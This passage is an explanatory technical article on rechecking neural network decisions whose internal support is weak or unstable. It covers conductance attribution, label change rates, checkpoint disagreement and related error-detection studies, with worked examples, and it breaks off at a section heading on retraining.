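# Rechecking a neural network's decisions when their internal support is weak or unstable

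## What does it mean to recheck a decision because its support is unstable?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, that a training procedure adjusts using examples. The network turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into activity in successive layers of simple units, and the last layer produces a decision, such as a label, the next word of an answer, or a steering angle. Good networks decide correctly most of the time, but a user who sees only the output can't easily tell which decisions are wrong. Rechecking tries to find these mistakes by examining what happens inside the network. A monitor measures how strongly and how steadily the network's internal features support each decision, and decisions with weak or unstable support are checked again.

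There is no standard method for this. The parts come from research on attribution (working out which internal units produced an output), on the stability of predictions, on abstention (letting a classifier decline to answer) and on the self-correction of language models. Put together, they make a loop of five steps:

1. The network makes a decision.
2. A monitor measures the support for that decision.
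3. The monitor boils the measurement down to one number, the *trigger score*, and compares it with a threshold.
4. A decision whose trigger score crosses the threshold becomes a *flagged decision* and goes to a *recheck*, meaning any second evaluation, whether by the same network, another system or a person.
5. If the recheck gives a different answer, a rule settles which answer stands.

*Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2021) describes SelfChecker, a system that runs all five steps. SelfChecker learns from the training data what each layer's activity usually looks like for each class. It then finds which class each layer's activity most resembles on a new input. In the paper's example, a small network with three such layers misclassifies a handwritten 6 as a 1. The activity resembles a 1 in the first layer and a 6 in the next two. Most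 layers therefore disagree with the output, which is grounds for an alarm, and SelfChecker uses a vote among the layers to suggest 6 instead. For a handwritten 3, the layers give 3, 3 and 2. Most agree with the network's output of 3, so SelfChecker raises no alarm.

The full SelfChecker system uses only the layers that worked best on held-out data. A second, weighted vote proposes a replacement for the network's original answer, and SelfChecker drops the alarm if the two match. It uses resemblance to past activity as a proxy for support and does not compute how much any feature contributed to the output.

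### Features, scores and probabilities

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers mean by "feature": a single neuron; a direction in the space of activations (a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons); an entry in a dictionary of such patterns that a helper network has learned; and a node in a circuit, the subnetwork behind some behaviour. A researcher can directly change any of them.

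Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature more broadly than a single neuron, as a structure in the activation space whose activity predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. It adds that the structure a researcher finds may be only one of several that represent the same concept. For example, a direction that steers a language model towards refusing requests may not be the only structure that represents refusal in that model. A monitor that measures only that direction could then register weak support while the model relies on another structure.

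Here, a *supporting feature* is an internal unit, channel or direction whose activity pushes the network towards the decision it made. The feature doesn't have to correspond to anything people have a name for.

Researchers can compare supporting features because their effects roughly add up. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, every component reads from a shared vector and adds its output to it. Barez and colleagues show, by unrolling the layers, that the final vector is the encoded input plus all the components' outputs. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes how the same vector also splits approximately into feature directions, each multiplied by that feature's activation. If we write the vector as *x* ≈ Σ *aᵢdᵢ*, with activations *aᵢ* and directions *dᵢ*, and the network scores an output *c* by taking the product *w_c · x*, then feature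 *i* contributes *aᵢ(w_c · dᵢ)* to the score. This contribution is the *feature strength* on a given input. The sum is this simple only near the output. For earlier layers, researchers need an attribution method such as conductance, which divides the score among the units of a layer.

A classifier has one score for each possible output and picks the highest. To turn scores into something that looks like confidence, it applies the softmax function:

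*p_c* = exp(*s_c*) / Σ exp(*s_j*)

Only the differences between scores matter in this formula. With two classes, scores of 12 and 7 give the higher-scoring class a probability of 99.3%, and so do scores of 2 and −3. The gap between the chosen output's score and the next-highest score is the *margin*. A high softmax probability means that the margin is wide, but it doesn't show which features produced it.

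In *Leveraging Model Interpretability and Stability to increase Model Robustness* (Wu, Michel and Briot, 2019), an image classifier labelled a photograph of an orange as "matchstick" with a softmax probability of 0.991, close to the 0.999 it gave a real matchstick. The real matchstick's score came mostly from a few channels that regularly respond to matchsticks. Those channels contributed much less to the orange's score, which came from small contributions across the whole layer. A decision has *weak support* when, as with the orange, the features that usually back it contribute little.

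The orange example is not unusual. When Xiao and colleagues trained a standard network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 63% of its wrong predictions had a softmax probability above 80%.

A correct answer can also rest on poor grounds. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) masked CIFAR-10 images pixel by pixel, keeping only the pixels a network needed to stay at least 99% confident. On average, these made up under 5% of the image and formed scattered dots that a person would not recognise as anything. The pixels still carried real statistical regularities of the dataset, and classifiers trained on them alone lost little accuracy.

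Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, trained classifiers to detect dysarthria, a disorder of speech muscle control, on recordings from the TORGO collection. With one set of acoustic measurements, the classifier scored 0.82 on full recordings and 0.90 on the silent stretches alone (on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect). Something other than speech evidently reveals the label, perhaps the microphone or the room. But this doesn't prove that a classifier trained on full recordings uses the silence. The difference between the two scores also means little, because TORGO has only fifteen speakers, with about three of them in the test set.

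The loop rechecks only decisions whose support is weak or unstable, so it misses *stable errors*, which are wrong decisions that look well supported and don't change under disturbance. For example, a network that has learned to rely on the room will show strong, steady support whenever the room is there, even when its answer is wrong.

### Weak is different from unstable

*Unstable support* means that the contributions, or the decision they produce, change under small disturbances that should not matter, such as a slight shift of the image, a rewording of the question or a tiny change to the weights. Rounding is perhaps the clearest example. *Automated Numerical Stability Analysis of Deep Learning Operators* (Chen, 2026) reports that one popular 16-bit number format keeps about 2.4 decimal digits, compared with 7.2 for the ordinary 32-bit format. If a photograph's label changes when the hardware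 keeps fewer digits, the change is due to rounding rather than anything in the photograph.

*Decision stability* is the share of such disturbances that leave the decision unchanged. Researchers also report the complement, such as a label change rate, which is the share of slightly altered copies of the network that give a different answer.

A toy model shows how weakness and instability differ. Suppose a network chooses between two outputs, and the margin is the sum of two contributions, one for the chosen output and one against it. Each contribution carries independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, representing the disturbances, so the noise in the margin has standard deviation σ√2. The decision flips when noise pushes the margin below zero, which happens with probability Φ(−margin / (σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

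| Decision | Contributions | Noise in each | Margin | Total noise | Softmax probability | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 and −0.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.28 | 82% | below one in ten million |
| B | 4.0 and −2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.41 | 82% | 14% |
| C | 0.3 and −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 55% | 24% |

A and B have the same margin, and so the same softmax probability, but A almost never flips while B flips about one time in seven. Feature strength doesn't identify B as unstable either, because B has the strongest supporting feature of the three. B is unstable because its margin is the difference between a large push for the output and a large push against it, both of them noisy. This instability can be detected only by disturbing the decision or measuring the noise in some other way.

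C has weak support and a small margin, an ordinary problem that is already visible in its softmax probability of 55%. Weak support can still be stable. If the noise in each of C's contributions is 0.05 instead of 0.2, the decision flips only about 0.2% of the time, though the contributions are just as weak.

This comparison depends heavily on the noise being independent across features. Features in a real network respond to the same input, and if a disturbance strengthened both of B's features by the same amount, the effects would cancel and B would hold. So a monitor can't measure instability just by adding up the variances of single features. The chance of a flip also differs from the chance of an error, since A could be stable but wrong, and its stability would then make the error harder to find.

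### Whose stability?

Papers use "stability" for at least three different properties, and a result about one of them says little about the others.

Decision stability belongs to one decision by one trained network, and it is the property that can trigger a recheck.

A training method can also be stable or unstable. *Bias and the Quantification of Stability* defines a method's stability as the expected agreement between two models it learns from two samples of the same data source. Agreement is the probability that both models put a random input in the same class. Turney, the paper's author, was motivated by factory engineers who used learned decision trees to find the causes of low yield. They lost confidence when a new batch of data produced a radically different tree, even though the trees predicted well. Turney prefers to measure agreement on inputs drawn uniformly from all possible combinations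 of attributes, because two trees that rely on different but correlated attributes will agree on ordinary data. Uniform sampling breaks the correlation and reveals the difference between the trees.

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2022) observe in *Neural Network Decision-Making Criteria Consistency Analysis via Inputs Sensitivity* that a neural network's overall performance usually varies little from one training run to the next. This doesn't show how each trained network forms its predictions. Carter and colleagues took the 5% of pixels that one network had relied on and gave them to a second network of the same design, trained separately. The first network classified these pixels with 94.8% accuracy, while the second reached only 25.8%. This result is about training and doesn't identify any particular decision as suspect.

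A decision's explanation can be unstable even when the decision itself is stable. Suppose two features contribute 2.0 and 1.0 to a margin, and after a small disturbance they contribute 1.0 and 2.0. The margin is still 3.0, so the decision is unchanged, but the explanation now ranks the second feature as more important than the first. A monitor would flag this decision if it tracked the contributions, but not if it tracked only the output. The reversal may also come from noise in the attribution method's estimates rather than from anything unusual in the network.

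### Judging the parts of the loop

Trigger scores are usually evaluated by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) explains this as the chance that a randomly chosen wrong decision gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose two wrong decisions score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong decision scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC measures only how well the scores rank decisions, not whether they can be read as probabilities of error, which *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, measures separately.

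AUROC also doesn't account for how common errors are. Wu and colleagues' detector combined feature contributions with label change rate and reached an AUROC of 0.946 on validation images from 100 classes. On 5,000 test images, the network made 556 errors. The detector flagged 495 of them, but it also flagged 630 of the 4,444 correct decisions, so *false alarms* (correct decisions that get flagged) outnumbered the errors caught. The choice of threshold depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm.

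The effect of a recheck depends on two more numbers. The *repair rate* is the share of wrong decisions that it turns right, and the *damage rate* is the share of right decisions that it turns wrong. Wu and colleagues did not run a recheck. They assumed that specialists would get all 1,125 flagged images right and reported a resulting accuracy of 98.4%, though 61 missed errors should give 98.8%. An imperfect recheck could lower accuracy. If it repaired half of the 495 errors and damaged 40% of the 630 correct decisions, it would gain about 248 right answers and lose 252.

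Most of the evidence covers either flagging poorly supported decisions or reconsidering decisions, but not both. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) compares how well three measures rank correct decisions above failures: the margin, the disagreement under altered inputs, and a score from saliency maps (pictures of which pixels mattered). *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets a threshold that limits false alarms while a robot carries out a task, and measures how well and how early the alarm catches failures. Both papers test flagging. In much of the work on self-correction in language models, the model reconsiders its answers, often all of them, without using a measurement of internal support to select which ones.

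SelfChecker is a useful example because Xiao and colleagues measured both its alarms and its replacement answers. Averaged over their image classifiers, it raised an alarm on 60.56% of wrong predictions and 2.04% of correct ones. Its replacement answers raised accuracy by about 0.14 percentage points on the ten-class datasets but lowered it by about 0.65 points on the hundred-class dataset, even though SelfChecker caught the largest share of errors there. For one network on that dataset, it flagged 84% of wrong predictions and under 7% of correct ones, but using the replacement answers still lowered accuracy from 66.79% to 66.16%.

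## How is the strength of the features behind a decision measured?

Activity is the most obvious measure of a feature's strength, but it doesn't show whether the feature raises or lowers the chosen class's score. Most image networks use ReLU units, which output either zero or a positive number, and the effect of a positive output depends on the weights that come after it. Multiplying the activity by the gradient (the rate at which the score changes when the activity changes slightly) gives the direction. But the gradient only describes tiny changes around the current input, so it can be zero even when a feature matters a great deal.

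Suppose a unit *y* = 3*x* feeds an output *z* = min(*y*, 1). As the input *x* rises from 0 to 1, *y* rises from 0 to 3 and *z* rises from 0 to 1. The unit is the only route to the output, so it should get all the credit. But *z* stops growing once *y* reaches 1, so at *x* = 1 the gradient is zero, and so is activity times gradient. This problem is called saturation. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) uses a similar example to motivate its measure, *conductance*.

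### Conductance, step by step

Conductance builds on an older method called integrated gradients, which divides a score among the input values, such as pixels. The method starts from a blank reference input *x′*, usually a black image, and turns it gradually into the real input *x*. At a point α between 0 and 1, the image is *x′* + α(*x* − *x′*). If *F* is the score of the chosen class, pixel *i* gets the credit

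IG*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) ∫₀¹ (∂*F*/∂*xᵢ*) dα

with the gradient evaluated at each point along the way. The credits of all the pixels add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*), because integrating a rate of change along a path gives the total change.

The next step is to find how much of this credit flows through one hidden unit. Pixels affect the score only through the units of the layer, so by the chain rule ∂*F*/∂*xᵢ* is the sum, over all units *y* in the layer, of (∂*F*/∂*y*)(∂*y*/∂*xᵢ*). Conductance keeps the term for a single unit and adds it up over the pixels:

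Cond*ᵧ* = Σ*ᵢ* (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) ∫₀¹ (∂*F*/∂*y*)(∂*y*/∂*xᵢ*) dα

The terms for all the units add up to the full gradient, so the conductances in a layer also add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*), provided that every route from input to output passes through that layer. If a black image scores 2 for "matchstick" and a photograph scores 12, the layer's conductances add up to 10, and some are negative. The conductance of a channel (a group of units that detect the same pattern in different parts of the image) is the sum of its units' conductances.

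This formula is slow to compute because it treats every pixel separately. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a shortcut. On a straight path, *xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ* is the speed at which pixel *i* changes. The sum of (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*)(∂*y*/∂*xᵢ*) over all pixels is therefore the speed at which the unit itself changes, and the formula becomes

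Cond*ᵧ* = ∫₀¹ (∂*F*/∂*y*)(d*y*/dα) dα

At each small step from the blank image to the real one, the method multiplies the change in the unit by how much the score depends on that unit at that point. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) applies the formula to models that rank search results, and explains the intuition that a unit is not important to the decision if it reacts while the model's output stays the same.

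In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over *n* steps:

Cond*ᵧ* ≈ Σ*ₖ* (∂*F*/∂*y* at step *k*) × (*yₖ* − *yₖ*₋₁)

With ten steps, the toy unit rises by 0.3 each time. The gradient is 1 at the end of the first three steps, when *y* is 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and 0 at the end of the other seven. Multiplying each gradient by 0.3 and adding the results gives 0.9, close to the exact value of 1.

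Shrikumar and colleagues tested whether ten steps are enough, using a network that recognises handwritten digits. They reset a tenth of a layer's neurons to the values those neurons had for a black image, then compared the actual change in score with the change predicted from the conductances. In the first layer they tested, the average error was 457.9 with ten steps and 458.5 with a hundred. But multiplying a single gradient by each neuron's difference from its reference value gave a similar error, 457.3. Saturation evidently made little difference in this test, so the result doesn't show that ten steps are enough for a network where saturation is common.

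Shrikumar and colleagues also tried DeepLIFT, an earlier method that compares activities directly with their reference values and needs no integral. It cut the error in the second layer from about 256 to 146 and ran in 15 seconds instead of 564. But it can assign different contributions in two networks that compute the same function.

Measured support also depends on which score is used. A unit that raises every class's score by the same amount has positive conductance for the chosen class, but it doesn't change the margin or the decision. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting each unit's average contribution across all classes. Without this correction, a monitor will count some units as support even though they don't favour the chosen class over the others.

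### Does conductance find the features that matter?

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance by switching off channels in an Inception network, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each of 100 photographs, they switched off the ten channels with the highest conductance, one at a time, and recorded how far the score dropped. The drop had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance, 0.07 with activity alone and 0.92 with activity times gradient. They attribute the higher correlation for activity times gradient to the test, since switching off one channel at a time is much like measuring a gradient. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the test can't show that conductance is a better measure than activity times gradient.

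A second test is more favourable to conductance. Dhamdhere and colleagues used each measure to pick channels, then trained a simple classifier on those channels alone. With five channels, those picked by conductance gave an average accuracy of 68.9% over four tasks, and those picked by activity times gradient gave 56.9%. With twenty channels, the accuracies were closer, at 87.8% and 84.4%. The tasks were small, with five labels each and about 20 test images per label.

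They also counted how many high-conductance channels they had to switch off before the network changed its answer. The average was 3.7, out of 5,484 channels in the layers they studied, and only three of the 100 images needed more than ten. If each decision depends on only a few channels, a monitor can learn which ones usually support a given class and detect when they are weak.

Dhamdhere and colleagues found a different pattern in a text classifier that judges whether a review is positive or negative. A relatively large number of its 256 filters influenced each decision, and the final score was usually the sum of positive and negative contributions. A short list of the filters that usually support an answer would miss much of what determines this classifier's decisions.

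The measurement itself can also be unstable. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) points out that gradient-based methods can give drastically different results for similar inputs. Averaging the results over many slightly altered inputs makes them steadier but multiplies the computation required. So when a feature looks faint on one input, the attribution method may be the cause.

### Faint features in wrong decisions

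Wu and colleagues made an early attempt to use conductance to detect errors in two image classifiers, InceptionV3 and the smaller ResNet20. In one example, a network mistook an orange for a matchstick. The orange's matchstick score before softmax was 11.7, fairly close to the 15.8 for a real matchstick, but the usual matchstick channels contributed much less to the orange's score.

To see whether this held more generally, they took the three channels with the highest average conductance for each of four classes. They then compared the averages for images that the network correctly put in the class with those for images that it wrongly put there:

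| Predicted class | Leading channel, correct → wrong | Second channel, correct → wrong | Third channel, correct → wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matchstick | 1.62 → 0.247 | 0.832 → 0.182 | 0.723 → 0.685 |
| Orange | 0.941 → 0.367 | 0.910 → 0.460 | 0.838 → 0.400 |
| Stingray | 1.03 → 0.704 | 0.553 → 0.508 | 0.501 → 0.481 |
| Bison | 1.89 → 0.653 | 0.623 → 0.186 | 0.546 → 0.637 |

The top matchstick channel is more than six times as strong in correct predictions as in wrong ones. But the third matchstick channel and two of the stingray channels are almost equally strong in both, and the third bison channel is stronger in wrong predictions. A monitor that used only the top three channels would work much better for oranges than for stingrays.

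Wu and colleagues chose these channels because they were strong in correct predictions, so almost any other set of images would probably score lower on them. The comparison also gives averages without a measure of spread, so it doesn't show how often an individual wrong prediction scores low on these channels.

Wu and colleagues built their detector from the whole pattern of channel strengths, not just these three channels, because they noticed that an error can also show up as unusual strength in a channel that is normally weak for the class. The detector is a second, smaller network with two hidden layers of 200 units each. For InceptionV3, its input is 2,048 conductances, one for each channel in the last convolutional layer. (The averages in the table come from an earlier layer.) The detector learns from examples to classify the first network's predictions as right or wrong, and its output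 is the trigger score.

On validation images, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.927 for ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. For InceptionV3, it reached 0.944 on a random 50-class subset of ImageNet and 0.941 on a random 100-class subset. The 0.944 is the least certain because the classifier was right on 98.1% of that set's 2,500 validation images, so the AUROC depends on fewer than 50 errors. The other two sets contained hundreds of errors or more. Adding the label change rate improved the AUROC slightly in all three cases.

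These results show that the pattern of contributions carries information about errors, but not how much of that information comes from faint features, since the detector could use any combination of channels. It could also partly reconstruct the score, because the conductances in a layer add up to the score minus the blank image's score. Wu and colleagues compare their detector with the label change rate but report no AUROC for the softmax probability, which requires no extra computation, so it's hard to know what the conductances add. Computing them takes eleven forward passes per image, plus the gradient calculations.

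### Reading features when the true ones are known

Nobody knows exactly which features a photograph classifier ought to detect in a given image, so it's hard to check whether a measured strength is right. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) studies a much simpler network where this can be checked. The network receives a string of 128 zeros and ones and decides whether it contains four ones in a row. The true features are the positions where such runs start.

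The network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. It gives each run of four ones a code rather than reserving a neuron for each position. A code is a set of neurons, about 13 on average, that respond together when the run is present. Different codes share neurons. Adler and colleagues call this scheme *feature channel coding*.

A smaller network in the same paper shows why a single neuron's activity is ambiguous. The network checks whether both members of any of several pairs of inputs are on. Inputs 3 and 11 form one pair, and their code has six neurons. Inputs 3 and 4 belong to different pairs, but their codes share two neurons, so switching on these two inputs partly activates the code for a pair that isn't there. The network avoids a false "yes" because the whole code responds less strongly, and because another neuron pushes the other way. (Researchers who study language models face similar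 overlaps and often use sparse autoencoders, helper networks that try to separate the features.)

For the four-in-a-row network, Adler and colleagues read the features using a strength threshold. They counted a run as present only if every neuron in its code was active enough, with the required level calculated from the weights. They repeated this for 50 training runs, with 2,000 test strings each:

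| | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold readout | 6.82% | 7.66% |
| The network's own answer | 0.71% | 1.65% |

The readout also found exactly the right set of runs in 82.63% of strings, although the network was never trained to find them. Many of its mistakes were near misses, such as finding only the first of two overlapping runs.

The readout uses only the neurons that push towards "yes", and leaving out those that push towards "no" probably explains part of the gap. A monitor that measures only the features supporting a decision has the same limitation.

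Adler and colleagues present the readout as evidence that the codes are central to the computation, not as an error flag, and it would work poorly as one. About half of the strings contain a run, so the readout is wrong about 7.2% of the time and the network about 1.2%. If a monitor flagged every string on which the two disagreed, about six in seven flags would be false alarms, even if the readout were right every time the network was wrong. So even in a tiny network with known features, a measurement of their strength can be much less reliable than the decision it is supposed to check.

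### Comparing a decision with past cases

Like SelfChecker, some other methods compare the network's activity on a new input with its activity on training examples instead of measuring contributions. *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers* (2017) did this by estimating the local density of points in the network's embedding space, where similar inputs are close together. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) extended the comparison to every layer.

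One method first records each layer's activity on every training example. For a new input, it finds the 75 training examples with the most similar activity in each layer and counts how many of these neighbours have a label other than the one being considered. This count is called the *nonconformity*, and a high count means the training data gives the label little support.

The method judges whether the new count of mismatches is high by comparing it with the counts from a calibration set, which contains labelled examples that the network did not train on. The share of calibration examples with at least as many mismatches is the label's *p*-value. The method picks the label with the highest *p*-value, and this value is the *credibility* of the decision. It also reports a *confidence*, which is 1 minus the second-highest *p*-value.

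Suppose a network has four layers, which gives 300 neighbours, and 30 of them disagree with the label "7". If 60 of 750 calibration examples had 30 or more mismatches, the credibility is 60/750, or 8%. If every other label has far more mismatches and a *p*-value near zero, the confidence is close to 100%. The label "7" is then clearly the best available, but the input still looks unusual for a "7". Credibility is the more useful measure of support, but it isn't the probability that the label is right. A credibility of 8% means that 8% of calibration examples had support at least as poor for their true label.

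Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs. Replacing the network's answer with the neighbours' answer hardly changed accuracy, which went from 99.2% to 99.1% on the digits, from 90.6% to 90.9% on the house numbers and from 93.4% to 93.6% on the traffic signs. On distorted images and images from classes the network had never seen, they report credibility below 10%, while the ordinary network's softmax probability was between 20% and 50%. On normal test images, softmax probability tracked accuracy more closely than credibility did, though it was above 0.8 for almost all of them. The method's clearest advantage here is therefore in recognising unfamiliar inputs, whereas Wu and colleagues studied ordinary mistakes.

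Neighbour support also differs from feature strength. Two inputs count as neighbours if they produce similar activity across a whole layer, including activity that has no effect on the output. If few of the orange's neighbours were matchsticks, the decision would be suspicious, but this wouldn't show which channels had produced the matchstick score.

### Asking people whether the features fit

People can also judge whether the features behind a decision make sense. In *Improving Transparency of Deep Neural Inference Process*, Kuwajima, Tanaka and Okutomi (2019) tried this with CaffeNet, an older image classifier. For each class, they found the five channels in one layer that were most often highly active on training images. For a new image, they showed up to three channels from the predicted class's list that were also highly active on that image. An annotator had already labeled each channel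 with what it responds to, such as "animal legs" or "furs".

Online workers were then asked whether the features matched the image, with the network's label hidden, and whether an object with these features would belong to the predicted class, with the image hidden. Twenty workers answered each question for each of 320 images, and 75% of the answers to the first question and 70% of those to the second were positive. Both ratings tended to be high when the network was right and varied much more when it was wrong.

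Scattered ratings are a weak signal for any one decision, and the paper's examples show that they can mislead in both directions. The network correctly recognised a baseball with a softmax probability of 1.0, but workers could not connect the listed features with a baseball. In another image, a small bird sat among roof tiles in a squiggly pattern, and the network labelled the image "snake". The features included squiggles, which were in the picture and do suggest a snake, so a person who checked only whether the features fitted the image and the label could easily have approved this mistake.

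The descriptions also introduce errors. For a cassette player, the listed features included "rubber tires", probably because the channel responded to round speakers. Workers may have rejected a sensible feature because it was described wrongly.

### Removing the strongest support

*Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (Jha, Raj and colleagues, 2019) proposes measuring the support for a decision by removing some of it. The method works on input values such as pixels and requires only the trained network, with no training data or calibration set.

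The *attribution-based confidence* method first finds each pixel's attribution, using integrated gradients or a similar technique. It then divides the attribution by the pixel's value to estimate how sensitive the score is to that pixel. If two pixels both have an attribution of 0.6 but their values are 0.2 and 0.6, the ratios are 3 and 1. The method scales these ratios into probabilities, here 75% and 25%, and uses them to choose which pixels to reset to the blank reference value. It makes many altered copies of the image this way. The confidence is the share of copies for which the network gives the same answer as it did for the original image.

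Choosing pixels by their attribution makes the sampling efficient. Most of the many pixels in a photograph have little influence on the decision, so resetting pixels at random would usually leave the decision unchanged. Choosing them this way relies on the attributions being roughly right. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) discusses the method as a safeguard for systems in operation. It notes that developers would have to justify this assumption and would probably also need a separate monitor for the system's environment.

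The method works well against adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that cause a network to misclassify an image. Jha and colleagues show a photograph of a yawl, a type of sailing boat, which the network still labels correctly after they mask the pixels with the highest attributions. With a patch added, the network labels the image a banana, but masking the top pixels often changes that label. *Self Improving Cyber Physical System*, a poster about the same method, reports that masking 0.4% of attributions changed nearly 80% of the labels on images with patches.

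Jha and colleagues tested a digit classifier on unfamiliar images. Confidence was above 0.85 for 70% of ordinary digits, compared with 19% of pictures of clothing and 26% of letters in various fonts. The groups clearly differ, but a threshold of 0.85 would also flag 30% of the ordinary digits. Many of those decisions would be correct, because networks usually classify about 99% of these digits correctly, as Papernot and McDaniel's did. The experiments cover shifted and attacked inputs but don't measure how well the confidence score separates right from wrong answers on ordinary images.

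The two 2019 studies also differ on what poor support looks like. In Wu and colleagues' example, the correct decision depended mostly on a few channels, while the wrong one drew on small contributions from many. Jha and colleagues observe that wrong decisions on adversarial and unfamiliar inputs often depend on a small, concentrated set of pixels. Both can be true, since the first concerns hidden channels and an ordinary mistake, while the second concerns pixels and unusual inputs. A monitor therefore can't treat concentrated support as a good or bad sign in general.

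Attribution-based confidence resembles decision stability, except that it removes the pixels that matter most to the decision. A correct decision can fail the test if the evidence for it is confined to a small part of the image, such as the short stroke that distinguishes a 7 from a 1.

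## How is the stability of a decision measured?

Most measures of decision stability are versions of one formula. If *f*(*x*) is the original decision on an input *x*, and *f₁*(*x*) to *f_B*(*x*) are the decisions under *B* disturbances, then

instability(*x*) = (number of disturbances *b* for which *f_b*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)) / *B*

Decision stability is 1 minus this number. Researchers have varied the weights, the training run, the training data and the random choices a language model makes as it writes. Some measures compare layers or feature contributions instead of final answers.

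The number of disturbances tested limits how precise the result can be. If a decision would change under 10% of all possible disturbances, an estimate from 100 independent disturbances has a standard error of 3 percentage points, compared with 13 points for an estimate from five.

### Changing the weights

In *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing* (2018), Wang, Dong and colleagues made many copies of a trained network, each with a small random change. They defined the *label change rate* as the share of copies that disagreed with the original about an input's label. They wanted to detect adversarial samples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool the network, but they also measured the rate for ordinary images that the network got wrong. In an earlier paper, *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing*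 (2018), they altered the input instead of the network.

Wu and colleagues tested the label change rate on ordinary mistakes, using the same image classifiers as for their conductance detector. They made copies of the network trained on 100 ImageNet classes and altered between 0.15% and 0.25% of the convolutional kernels, the small grids of weights that a layer slides across an image. The alterations either added random noise or inverted activations. They discarded any copy with less than 90% of the original network's accuracy and kept 100 copies for each setting.

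Inverting activations at a rate of 0.2% worked best. The average label change rate was 0.07 for correct predictions and 0.42 for wrong ones. But the standard deviations were 0.14 and 0.23, so a label change rate of 0.2 would not be unusual in either group. With random noise at the same 0.2% rate, the averages were only 0.02 and 0.23, so a threshold chosen for one kind of alteration won't suit the other.

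Larger changes to the network separate right and wrong predictions more clearly, but more of the changed copies fail the accuracy requirement, so producing enough usable ones takes longer. Adding copies improved the AUROC only until there were around 100.

Wu and colleagues also trained a small network to combine the label change rate with the output of their conductance detector. These are the AUROCs on validation images:

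| Images | Label change rate | Conductance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.887 | 0.927 | 0.933 |
| ImageNet, 50 classes | 0.931 | 0.944 | 0.957 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 0.901 | 0.941 | 0.946 |

Conductance did better than the label change rate on all three sets, and combining them added between 0.005 and 0.013. On the 100-class test images, the combination caught slightly fewer errors than conductance alone (89.0% against 89.6%), but it also flagged fewer correct predictions (14.2% against 15.3%).

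The gain was larger on the 50-class test images, where the share of errors caught rose from 88.6% to 96.0% and false alarms fell from 18.0% to 15.8%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to this network's higher accuracy, since Wang and colleagues had found that the label change rate works better for more accurate networks. That may be right, but the network made only about 175 errors on these images, so the improved method caught only about 13 more.

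The label change rate needs 100 forward passes for each decision, one through each copy, while conductance needs 11. The copies can be made in advance and reused for every input, but the system has to store them. On the 100-class images, combining the two measures takes ten times as many forward passes as conductance alone and raises AUROC by 0.005.

### Disagreement during training

Developers often save checkpoints, which are copies of the network at different stages of training, and these can replace the randomly altered copies. *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues, 2022) compares the label from each checkpoint with the label from the final network. The paper's system gives no answer if the labels from too many late checkpoints differ from the final one.

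Early disagreement is less informative, because a network that has barely started training gets many easy inputs wrong. The score therefore gives later checkpoints more weight:

score(*x*) = Σ*ₜ* *vₜ* · [*fₜ*(*x*) ≠ *f_T*(*x*)]

Here *fₜ* is the network at checkpoint *t*, and *f_T* is the final network. The bracket equals 1 if the labels differ and 0 otherwise, and the weight *vₜ* grows as training goes on.

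Suppose there are ten checkpoints, the last of which is the final network, with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. One image gets a label different from its final one at checkpoints 1, 2 and 3, and those weights add up to a score of 0.6. Another differs at checkpoints 2, 8 and 9, which gives 1.9. Both images have three disagreements, but the second scores higher because its label was still changing near the end, while the first image's label settled early.

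A simpler score records only when the last disagreement happened. This score is noisy, because a single stray label at checkpoint 9 would make an otherwise steady image look as unstable as the second image above. Rabanser (2025) develops the method further in the doctoral thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* and finds that adding up the disagreements reduces this noise.

Rabanser and colleagues report that checkpoint disagreement matched or beat the best methods of the time on standard tests of abstention, which measure how accurate a classifier becomes as it declines more inputs. The method requires no extra training or change to the network's design, but it requires storing the checkpoints and running one forward pass through each. Its main practical limit is that it needs checkpoints saved during training, so it usually can't be applied to a network that another organisation released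 only in its final form.

### Retraining from scratch

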